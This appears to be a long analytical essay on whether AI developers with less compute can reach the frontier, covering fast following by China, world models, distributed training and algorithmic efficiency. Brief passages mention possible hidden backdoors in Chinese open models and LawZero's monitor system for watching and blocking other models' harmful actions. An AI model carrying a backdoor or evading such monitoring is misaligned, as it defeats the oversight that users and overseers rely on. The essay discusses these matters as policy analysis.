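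Security work partly has a ceiling and is partly a contest. Once a model can reliably find a certain kind of software flaw, a better model adds little for that purpose. But attackers and defenders also compete, and whichever side finds a flaw first can exploit it or patch it. UnHerd (2026) relayed a report in July that a new model from Zhipu rivalled Anthropic's Mythos at pinpointing security bugs, while Chinese models still lagged in working autonomously. One test is weak evidence, but the result fits the distinction between abilities that have a ceiling and those that don't. Scientific research is also partly a contest, because a company that finds a promising drug three months after a rival may find it already patented.

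Two other assumptions look weaker than they did in 2025. The original argument assumes that models learn by predicting a fixed body of human text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for reinforcement learning. It also assumes that everyone gets the same improvements in algorithms. If leaders keep some of those improvements secret but share others, followers will still converge with them by the paper's measures, but this could take far longer than a company or government can wait.

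### Who keeps the money

Even a leader that stays ahead might not earn much from it. In *Three theses on AI value capture* (May 2026), the economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saá-Requejo argued that model developers face both customers who can leave at any moment and suppliers with little competition.

The first argument for this view is that customers can switch. A business that buys a model's answers over the internet can change supplier by editing a setting, whereas people stay on Facebook because their friends are there. The business also keeps the data it would use to adapt the next model. If the leading developers all raised their prices, many customers could move to open-weight models, which limits what any developer can charge.

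A developer that does make a profit has to spend it on the next model or lose its lead. Garicano and Saá-Requejo compare this to the position of EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979, yet by 1980 the company needed a rescue. They blame its habit of spending all its scanner revenue on staying ahead.

EMI shows that a successful inventor can run out of money, but one case can't show how often this happens. Garicano and Saá-Requejo mention Google, which beat Microsoft in search although users could switch at any time. More searches improved Google's results, which attracted more searches. They doubt that AI developers can repeat this, because business contracts usually bar them from training on customers' data and because their lead over open models is smaller than Google's was over Microsoft. They accept that coding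 may be an exception. Easy switching could also help the leader, since customers can leave an inferior model as quickly as an expensive one.

The second thesis is that the suppliers have the market power. In 2025, AI chips took 9 percent of the output of the N3 manufacturing process at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and Garicano and Saá-Requejo cite a projection of 90 percent for 2027. Nvidia and the large cloud companies have multi-year contracts for this capacity that newcomers can't match. The suppliers' power is bad for the leaders' profits but probably worse for followers, who need the same chips and have less to offer for them.

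Garicano and Saá-Requejo's third thesis is that a lack of intelligence rarely limits an organisation. A tax authority could use today's models to find suspicious returns, but officials would still have to justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal. A model six months newer would hardly speed up that work. They also point to the $27 billion that the United States spent on digitising hospital records from 2009. More than a decade later, doctors were spending about half their day filling in those records.

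This is convincing for a tax office but less so for a software company, where a better agent can take over whole projects. A more capable model might also do some of the reorganising that now holds other businesses back.

### A shared model behind the frontier

Garicano and Saá-Requejo think Europe and other middle powers should concentrate on using AI well, which requires that nobody corners the market for models. They propose that a coalition fund a shared open-weight model "one or two tiers behind the frontier". The model would give members a fallback if the United States rationed access or a single company locked in its customers, and would otherwise serve as ordinary infrastructure.

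They consider this "probably affordable" and note that private investors put only $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025, compared with $286 billion in the United States. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cautions that the Chinese figure omits much of the state-directed money, so it is a poor guide to the cost of following closely.

Two readers raised good objections beneath the essay. One, a co-author of an earlier plan for a European "CERN for AI", cited a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro as evidence that Chinese open models are falling further behind, and would rather Europe built more compute. The other asked why Europe should spend public money to enter a business that the essay describes as unprofitable. The best answer is that the spending would be insurance, which doesn't have to make a profit. But cheap Chinese models already provide some of that insurance, and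 Brookings thinks they weaken the commercial case for building another model.

Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, explains why a country might not want to rely on open models. Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors, and their developers could stop releasing them; Alibaba kept its two latest Qwen models closed. American companies have little reason to give away a model that competes with their paid ones, and Meta withheld its Muse Spark partly for safety reasons. The essay supports national models as a permanent fallback but treats access to American frontier models as the priority.

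The main historical example for this view is South Korea's steelmaker POSCO. The World Bank advised against the project in 1969, but in 1981 it called the company the world's most efficient steel producer. Steel technology changes slowly, though, so a steelmaker can spend a decade mastering it, while a follower in AI has to keep replacing its model.

The suspension of Fable 5 in June shows that the risk of rationing is real. Features and Targets also cites reports that the US Treasury Secretary told the Japanese government, during a trip to Japan, that selected Japanese banks would get access to Mythos. Garicano and Saá-Requejo reply that countries that reorganise to use what is available will beat those with the newest models. They are probably right about most public services, but a model two tiers behind would be much less help to a bank defending itself against attackers who have Mythos.

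### China as a fast follower

Many observers think China is making a similar bet on a far larger scale. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls the strategy "fast follow". China works to match American chip production, which may take ten years. In the meantime it accepts that its models will be a year or two behind, and uses smuggled chips and copied methods to keep the lag from growing. It also deploys AI faster than the United States does in factories, robots, drones and weapons. An older model that runs tens of thousands of machines might be worth more than a newer one that answers questions in a data centre.

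Much of what the Chinese government does fits this description. Chan testified that its policymakers want AI to improve the whole economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at almost all intellectual work. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, the government's AI Plus plan calls for 70 percent integration of AI in six key areas by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China is also strong in the machines that AI would control. Brookings notes that it installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

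Chinese chips took 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of that market before 2023. Chan cites plans to raise the output of advanced chips fivefold, to 100,000 wafers a year, within one to two years. The most telling evidence may be that Beijing made it harder for Chinese developers to catch up. After Washington relaxed its limits on sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing restricted imports to favour its own chipmakers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A government that cared most about having the best model next year would probably have let its companies buy the chips.

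Some Chinese scholars would go further. Di, a professor at Renmin University, advises the government in *China's AI Strategy* to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to win developing countries over to Chinese AI, "even at a loss if necessary". This proposal is not government policy.

China may not have a single strategy. American Affairs argues that the central government has not yet chosen between several approaches, and reports that the heads of Moonshot and Zhipu want to reach AGI by scaling up language models, as their American rivals do. A shortage of chips may explain some of what looks like a decision to follow.

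The strategy is most vulnerable if AI progress suddenly accelerates. Astral Codex Ten argues that China's advantage in robots and drones would matter little if American models became superintelligent while Chinese ones were still a year or two away. Wang disagrees, arguing in a passage quoted by the Lowy Institute that Chinese developers would be well placed to follow closely even then. Wang adds that the United States might lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless its advantage were immediately decisive.

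## The view that a different route can reach the frontier

Unlike fast followers, who let the leader go first, some developers with little compute hope to reach the frontier themselves by doing something the leaders aren't doing. Some believe that scarcity helps, because it forces a developer to find efficient methods and makes risky designs worth trying. Others expect a new kind of AI to replace today's language models and remove much of the leaders' advantage. Others propose pooling chips that belong to many owners in many countries.

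### Scarcity as an advantage

Language models spend much of their compute on attention, the step that relates each piece of text to all the others. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, credits Chinese developers with making this step about ten times simpler. He says they looked for a more efficient method "instead of just throwing more compute at an inefficient technique", as American developers had done at first.

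Scarce compute may also encourage risky designs, as Epoch AI suggested. A failed run could set a leader back months while rivals are close behind. A developer that is already behind has less to lose, and it gains little from a safe run that produces a slightly worse copy of the leader's model, so it may as well gamble on a risky design.

But leaders rarely have to risk the big run, because they can also use their compute to run more trials on small models. Suppose that one idea in 20 is a real improvement, and that a follower can run 20 trials a year and a leader 200. On average, the follower will find one improvement a year and the leader ten, and the follower has a 36 percent chance of finding none in a given year. To keep up, the follower would have to choose its ideas so well that half of them worked. Burke calls American developers "token hogs" because they design their systems to explore,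 which helps them discover things but is wasteful if the aim is a cheap model.

Scarce compute is a more plausible advantage when small trials can't show whether a design works. The leader can't do hundreds of full-size runs either, so it may leave such a design alone until someone else has tried it. If a follower risks a full-size run and publishes the result, as DeepSeek usually does, the leader learns whether the design works without having to test it.

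Scarcity can also make developers cautious. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, a newsletter essay based on conversations in Beijing, reports that many Chinese developers wait for DeepSeek to release an open model and concentrate on post-training it. One person said that months of experiments could produce worse results than waiting. Others described buying data second-hand. An American developer might pay a supplier about $10 million for expert-labelled examples and one or two months of exclusive use, after which Chinese companies could buy part of the data for $1–2 million.

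These anecdotes are anonymous, and AI Proem gives reasons not to read too much into them. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion additional tokens, starting from its own earlier model, so it was not simply waiting. Still, if the anecdotes are even partly true, most Chinese developers that are short of compute respond by copying, and the case that scarcity leads to invention depends heavily on DeepSeek and one or two others.

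So far, efficiency has produced cheap models that are good enough for most work. Ameya Kanitkar, co-founder of the measurement company Larridin, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks Larridin tracks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the American price, but that American models are still better at the most complex ones. US agencies allege that six Chinese companies got much of their ability by training on American models' outputs, which China denies.

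### Betting on a new kind of AI

AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) is the best-funded attempt to replace the present approach. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, founded it in Paris after about 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and had about a dozen staff and no product in June.

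LeCun calls the idea that developers can scale language models up to human-level intelligence "simply false". He argues that because the models learn from text, they can't predict what their actions will do in the physical world. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his claim that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. LeCun also says that language models can't truly plan, which is hard to maintain now that they complete software projects that would take a person days. His doubts about physical work are more reasonable, since a written description of a factory leaves out most of what a robot has to deal with.

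AMI is building world models, which LeCun describes as letting an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). His design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A program that predicts video pixel by pixel wastes effort on details nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. A JEPA instead turns each image into a short list of numbers and predicts the next list.

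Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, give a simple version, which LeCun worked on at New York University. An encoder turns the image at time t into a representation z_t. A predictor takes z_t and the robot's action a_t and estimates the next representation, ẑ_{t+1}. Training minimises

‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ × R(Z).

The first term is the prediction error. If it were the only term, the encoder could give every image the same representation, and the predictor would always be right but useless. The second term prevents this by pushing the representations to spread out into a bell-shaped distribution, and λ sets the weight of this term. To reach a goal, the program encodes a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many sequences of actions and chooses the sequence that ends closest to the goal. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one chip in a few hours,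 so almost anyone can do research on this approach.

The clearest result from AMI itself came in October. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several of these models so that each level predicts further ahead than the one below. The top level makes a rough plan, and its predicted states become goals for the level below, down to the lowest level, which chooses the movements. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18 percent of attempts with one level and 73 percent with three. The higher levels had learned to track the robot's location and ignore the position of its legs.

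The gain did not extend to a block-pushing task, where three levels did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to supply enough training examples. With data from real robots, Zhang and colleagues checked the plans only against recordings. The research is promising but a long way from the factories, hospitals and wearable devices for which AMI Labs says it is building. Begeek's *World models* (2026) found in September that even some partners and suppliers of world-model companies didn't know exactly what products those companies were planning, perhaps because the companies feared that rivals would copy them.

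Leicht names AMI and LawZero among the new approaches that he considers "long shots". Research on world models gives some support to his argument that developers with more compute would have the advantage. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained JEPA predictors of between 22 million and 8 billion parameters at Meta, on 15,000 hours of video from 12 types of robot. The prediction error followed a scaling law,

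L(C) = A × C^(α − γ ln C) + E,

where E is the floor and A, α and γ are fitted constants. Unlike in the laws for language models, the exponent itself changes as compute grows. In simulation, only models trained with more than 10²² FLOP could solve the tasks that involved moving objects. On a real robot arm, smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were holding.

So compute matters on this route too, though the amounts are still tiny. A training run of 10²² FLOP uses about a three-hundredth of the compute that DeepSeek-V3 took, or roughly 7,000 hours on a single H100. A start-up with a billion dollars can easily afford that, and for now a shortage of robot data may limit it more than a shortage of chips. Having less compute would become a disadvantage later, once the method worked and the best results needed runs a thousand times larger.

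World Labs, another world-model company, may already have reached that stage. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduced the company's new model on 1 September and stated that performance improves with more training compute. Four weeks later the company agreed to join the chipmaker AMD, explaining that it needed to scale up and get "closer to the hardware" (World Labs, 2026).

Finding an approach first doesn't guarantee that a company will profit from it. Google's researchers published the Transformer in 2017, but OpenAI, then much smaller, used it to build the first hugely popular chatbot. This shows that a company with less compute can win, but also that anyone can use a published idea. AMI Labs intends to publish its research and release open-source software, so if its method works, Google and Meta will be able to read how. Hiring can also bring knowledge from such companies to AMI. French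 Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) reports that Mahmoud Assran, a senior researcher on RoboJEPA, has joined AMI.

LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, is only loosely a competitor because it has a different aim. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, launched it in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026) reports that Canada and Germany promised up to $300 million more in September 2026. Bengio's "Scientist AI" would give explanations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own, and could check what other AI systems propose to do.

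Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes LawZero's formal safety case for a system that would watch other models and block harmful actions. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough to use. It doesn't show that the system is capable enough to be useful, which for a monitor requires assessing the plans of the frontier models it watches. Judging a plan is often easier than making one, so a monitor might need less compute, but LawZero has yet to demonstrate this against the strongest models.

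### Pooling scattered chips

Ordinary training needs all its chips close together. Each group of chips processes different text and calculates an adjustment to every parameter, and the groups average their adjustments after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at four bytes per adjustment, each group has to send 40 gigabytes per step. A one-gigabit-per-second internet connection would take over five minutes to send that much, while the arithmetic for the step might take seconds.

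Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a way round this in *DiLoCo* (2023), short for distributed low-communication training. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Site k trains on its own data for H steps, typically hundreds, without contacting the others. It ends up with parameters θ_k.
3. Each site sends only its total change, Δ_k = θ − θ_k.
4. The sites average these changes and use the result to update θ. The update also includes some of the movement from earlier rounds, called momentum, which smooths out disagreements between sites.
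5. Every site receives the new θ and begins again.

With H = 500, the sites exchange data once for every 500 exchanges in ordinary training. Douillard and colleagues found that eight sites could match ordinary training this way, on models of up to 400 million parameters. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so quality tends to fall as developers add sites or lengthen the rounds.

Later versions also shrink each message. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100s on three continents. The machines exchanged changes every 100 steps and used one byte per number instead of four. Together, these measures cut the data sent by a factor of 400. In 2025 *Streaming DiLoCo* added a way to send the parameters a portion at a time while training continued, so chips didn't have to sit idle. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model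 that outside contributors trained over the internet, followed in March 2026. Its training method sends only the largest changes.

Applying the 6 × N × D rule to these models shows how small they still are:

| Model | Where the chips were | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Three continents | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | Contributors' sites, linked by internet | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
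| DeepSeek-V3 | One cluster | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | One cluster | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Covenant-72B took about a seventh of the compute of DeepSeek-V3 and an eightieth of that of Llama, both from 2024. Volunteers with a few gaming computers can't easily close the gap, because in the basic method every site has to hold a full copy of the model. Training a 72-billion-parameter model in the usual way takes over a terabyte of memory, nearly twice what a server with eight H100s has.

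National data centres would have no such trouble, and copies of a model trained at a few large sites would diverge less than copies trained at dozens of small ones. Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread out, because distant sites can generate the attempts and send back only text, as Prime Intellect did in 2025 for its 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2. These methods let a group use chips that are spread across distant sites, but they don't reduce the amount of arithmetic, so they don't make up for having too few chips.

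*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that these countries have enough between them to do so. Training is a fixed cost, like writing a book, while serving users is like printing copies. Countries could therefore share the cost of training one model and each run it on their own chips. Ten countries that each planned to train a model could instead train one with ten times the compute. By the scaling laws given earlier, this would remove about a third of the reducible error.

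The essay's figures for compute are less encouraging. American firms control nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute and China has 15 percent, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. By Epoch AI's worldwide count for the end of 2025, that tenth is about 2 million H100-equivalents, only slightly more than OpenAI alone had. Most of the chips in that tenth are presumably busy with other work. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 chips each by 2027. Even if each chip were worth two H100s, the five together would have much less compute than OpenAI had in 2025.

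The evidence on talent is weaker still. According to the essay, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That total includes people who left for California years ago, and a coalition would have to persuade them to come back.

Politics could be harder than either. Leicht expects Washington to try to break up a coalition by offering one member data centres and an exemption from export controls, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. DiLoCo offers some protection because every site has a full copy of the model. A country that left would slow the training run without stopping it, though it would keep its copy. The method also lets countries keep sensitive training data at home, which is the aim of a project between France's supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol. However, the model changes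 that sites exchange can reveal something about the data.

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as encouraging precedents. It also mentions ITER, the international fusion reactor, which is many years behind schedule. A coalition that ran even one year late would release a model comparable to ones the leaders had already replaced.

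### What would count as success

The scarcity argument holds only if a compute-poor developer produces a capability before the leaders do; offering a low price or publishing a clever paper isn't enough. A model that arrives later might owe its quality to copying. If the compute gap is tenfold, the developer's methods must also be about ten times as efficient as those the leaders are using at the time, and stay ahead long enough to matter.

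AMI would have to show real machines doing useful work that systems built on language models can't do even with far more compute. It would then have to keep its advantage for a year or two after Google or Meta had tried the same method. LawZero could succeed without a frontier model of its own if its monitor caught harmful actions by models stronger than itself and didn't block so much legitimate work that companies switched it off.

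A convincing test of pooled compute would be a training run of at least 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 80 times that of Covenant-72B, across sites with different owners. The run would have to finish on time and produce a model about as good as one trained at a single site with the same compute. A run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would only match the training compute of Meta's largest 2024 model, so a coalition would also need many more chips to reach the frontier.

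## Can better algorithms make up for fewer chips?

AI developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, and within a few years the compute required falls by more than a factor of ten. As Epoch AI pointed out, these improvements close a tenfold compute gap only if followers gain much more from them than leaders do.

### How quickly methods improve

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same level of performance. In 2024 Ho and colleagues did this for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the necessary pre-training compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year (2^(12/8.4)). The *International AI Safety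 Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year.

More recent estimates are higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 figure from Ho and colleagues of about 6-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries a more direct method, looking for models that matched an earlier model's ability with less compute. The gains ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10, but the researchers consider the method unreliable. If two models a month apart differed fivefold in compute, for example, the yearly rate would come out at 5¹², or 244 million. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the range of published estimates at 3- to 60-fold. These rates imply very different waits for a tenfold saving:

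| Estimate | Gain per year | Time to a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, low end | 1.8-fold | 48 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, central | 2.7-fold | 28 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, high end | 6.4-fold | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Median of direct comparisons | 10-fold | 12 months |
| Highest published estimate | 60-fold | 7 months |

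The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, but improvements in post-training also raise test scores. Prices are an even less reliable guide. *Efficiency vs Capability* cites evidence that the price of a fixed level of ability falls 9- to 900-fold a year, but this also reflects better hardware, pricing decisions and small models trained using larger ones. Roughly threefold a year is the best-supported figure for pre-training, and sixfold is a reasonable guess for ability as a whole.

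### Many gains grow with scale

A yearly average doesn't show who benefits. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tries to break the historical gain into its parts. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain over about a decade, and the improvements first added up in the 2025 paper fell short of this by a factor of 290 or more. Most of the shortfall disappeared once the paper allowed the gains to depend on how much compute a model used.

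At 2023 compute levels, they put the total gain at about 3,360-fold. Improvements that work equally well at any scale contributed a factor of only 2.6. Better balancing model size against the amount of training text, as the Chinchilla experiments showed how to do, contributed a factor of 3.7. The remaining factor of about 350 came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, with Transformers. For a tiny model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips over ten years. *Efficiency vs Capability* quotes a higher total of 6,930-fold, but the part that doesn't depend on scale is also 2.6-fold.

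As a rough estimate, suppose the gain from better algorithms rises smoothly from 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP to 3,360-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of the largest training runs of 2023. Each tenfold increase in compute then makes the gain about 1.8 times larger. A leader with ten times a follower's compute therefore has an advantage that would have required about 18 times the follower's compute with the old methods. The follower gets more from its compute than before, but having less compute than the leader puts it at a greater disadvantage.

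Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested individual techniques for this pattern. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only with a lot of compute. Their measure is the compute-equivalent gain,

CEG = C_b / C_e,

where C_b is the compute that the old method needs to reach some level of performance and C_e is what the new one needs. A CEG of 2 means that the technique halves the compute, and a CEG below 1 means that it wastes some.

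They first estimated the CEG of seven techniques from published results. They then trained small versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about 50 million or 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. If a modified model reached the ordinary model's final error in 25,000 steps, its CEG was 2.

| Technique | Type | CEG from published results | CEG at 50 million parameters | CEG at 110 million parameters |
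|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention (each token draws on only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory in use) | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embeddings (a way to encode word order) | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
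| Layer normalisation (keeps the numbers in a stable range) | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention (moves less data around the chip) | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three independent techniques together | Independent | not estimated | 3.48 | 1.80 |

FlashAttention leaves the amount of arithmetic unchanged, so its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is about 1, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

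The experiments support the distinction only weakly. The combined gain from the "independent" techniques fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which is odd for techniques that should work at any scale. The short runs may explain the drop, since training the full-size model to completion takes about 600,000 steps. The dependent techniques improved with size but never beat the baseline. The sparse attention result for the larger model also looks wrong, because its final error was lower than the baseline's (3.418 against 3.542), which by the paper's definition should give a CEG above 1.

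Still, the pattern for the Transformer is hard to dismiss. Sanderson and colleagues' estimate of 20- to 50-fold comes from 2017 translation models, and the figure implied for 2023 is about 350-fold. Small tests can also mislead developers. A developer who could run only the 50-million-parameter test would have concluded that sparse attention doubles the compute needed for training, and would probably have dropped it. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on chips would slow progress without stopping it, because compute-independent advances would continue, though by their own estimates these advances yield smaller gains than the compute-dependent ones.

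### What it takes to invent a better method

A follower could also try to invent more than its share of new methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute and hardware used to develop 36 pre-training improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, Barnett added up the compute for all the models trained in the paper that introduced it and recorded how much hardware the researchers had used.

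About half of the algorithmic methods studied could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half could have been developed on eight H100s. The Transformer was among those that needed little compute. All the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could now do in a little over a day. So a method can take very little compute to invent even if it helps mainly at enormous scale.

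Nine of the 36 inventions needed almost no compute because they do the same arithmetic faster, and a short test is enough to check them. The test may still need many chips. ZeRO, for example, which divides the memory needed for training among chips, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Among algorithmic inventions that took a significant amount of compute, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, a typical one in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1,000 H100s running for a month. A Chinese start-up could run one such project, but not hundreds at once.

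Barnett infers that American limits on chip exports probably won't slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. The inference is convincing for the first demonstration of an idea, but less so for the work before and after it. The estimates leave out failed experiments and most of the larger runs that confirm an idea, and both probably use a lot of compute. Epoch AI found that only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into final training runs, which suggests how much other work there is. Barnett also had to leave out the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and counted a minor adjustment the same as the Transformer.

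### What DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai saved

Chinese developers have worked hardest on making models cheap to train and run. Five techniques account for much of their reputation, and each saves something different:

| Technique | What it mainly saves | Known use by compute-rich developers |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse mixture of experts | Arithmetic, in training and serving | Google in Gemini 1.5, Meta in Llama 4 |
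| Latent attention | Memory in serving | Unknown |
| 8-bit training | Training time and memory | Meta in Llama 4 Behemoth |
| GRPO | Memory and arithmetic in reinforcement learning | Unknown |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Memory and arithmetic on long texts | Unknown |

"Unknown" may well mean "yes", since the leaders publish little about how they build their models.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, which reduces the compute it needs. Google's researchers did much of the early work on this design, and Chinese developers have taken it further. Z.ai's GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K3 activates 16 of its 896 experts. Sanderson and colleagues cite a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that matched Meta's dense Llama 2 7B with 40 percent of the compute. The drawback is that all the parameters still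 have to be stored in memory. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5 takes up 744 gigabytes, more than a server with eight H100s can hold.

**Latent attention.** When a language model writes, each of its layers compares the current token with the earlier ones. For every earlier token, the layer needs a key, which determines how relevant that token is, and a value, which carries its information. The chips cache these keys and values to avoid recalculating them. Each layer has many attention "heads" that make different comparisons, and in the original design each head has its own keys and values. On long texts, the cache can take up more memory than the model itself.

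DeepSeek's solution is to store one short, compressed list of numbers per token, from which every head can reconstruct its own key and value. Z.ai adopted the method for GLM-5. The technical notes *glm 5* list 64 heads, with 192 numbers in each key and 256 in each value. Storing them all would take

64 × (192 + 256) = 28,672 numbers

per token in every layer. The compressed list has 512 numbers, and DeepSeek's design adds 64 more to record the token's position, which makes 576. That is a fiftyfold saving, but few developers were still storing everything. An earlier Z.ai model, GLM-4.5, had 96 heads that shared eight sets of keys and values, with 128 numbers in each key and each value, or 2,048 numbers per layer. At two bytes per number, a text of 100,000 tokens requires:

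| Cache | Numbers per token and layer | Layers | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, if it stored every key and value | 28,672 | 78 | 447 GB |
| GLM-4.5, with shared keys and values | 2,048 | 92 | 38 GB |
| GLM-5, with latent attention | 576 | 78 | 9 GB |

The real saving for Z.ai was therefore about fourfold. It can serve about four times as many long conversations at once with the same memory, though training costs much the same. Companies with more compute had been working on this problem for years. In Google's 2019 multi-query attention, all attention heads share a single set of keys and values. According to Sanderson and colleagues, this made the writing stage of a translation model 12 times faster, and Google later used it in its PaLM model.

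GLM-5 also uses DeepSeek's version of sparse attention, which Z.ai's model card credits with "largely reducing deployment cost". Chinese developers thus cut costs by using each other's work as well as their own.

**Low-precision training.** Developers usually store each number in a training run in two bytes. An H100 can do one-byte arithmetic about twice as fast, and one-byte numbers take half the memory and half the time to move between chips. But one-byte numbers are so coarse that small values can round to zero. To reduce this problem in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale and kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. Training still takes the same number of operations, but each chip does more of them per hour, at most roughly doubling the speed. Anyone with recent Nvidia chips can use this method.

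**GRPO.** In reinforcement learning, the developer needs to know whether an attempt went better or worse than expected. A standard method trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict the score. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses an average instead. The model attempts the same problem several times, and an attempt with score r_i receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores.

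Suppose 2 of 8 attempts succeed and score 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely.

Dropping the second model roughly halves the number of parameters the developer has to train. But generating the attempts takes as much compute as before, and on hard problems GRPO can waste most of them. If a model succeeds 1 percent of the time, 92 percent of its groups of eight attempts will contain no success. Every attempt in such a group gets the same score, so the model learns nothing from it. A developer with plenty of compute can generate hundreds of attempts at each problem and find the rare successes.

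**Linear attention.** In ordinary attention, a text twice as long takes about four times as much work. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, mostly avoids this by keeping a table of fixed size. For each new token, a layer looks up the token's key in the table, compares the result with the token's actual value, and corrects the table by part of the difference. Older entries gradually fade. The work per token stays the same however long the text is.

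A fixed table can't hold every detail of a long text, so Moonshot uses Kimi Delta Attention in three out of every four layers and latent attention in every fourth layer. Only the latent attention layers have a cache that grows with the text, which cuts the growing part of the cache by about three-quarters. In the announcement on its Kimi website, Moonshot doesn't say how much compute this saves by itself. It says that K3's new design, training methods and data together make it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2. K2 came out a year earlier, so Moonshot improved at about the average rate that Ho and colleagues found for the field.

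### Z.ai's claim for GLM-5.4

On 23 November 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says has "intelligence levels comparable to 2T-3T parameter models". If this were true, Z.ai would have cut the model size needed for that level of intelligence by a factor of three or four in a single step.

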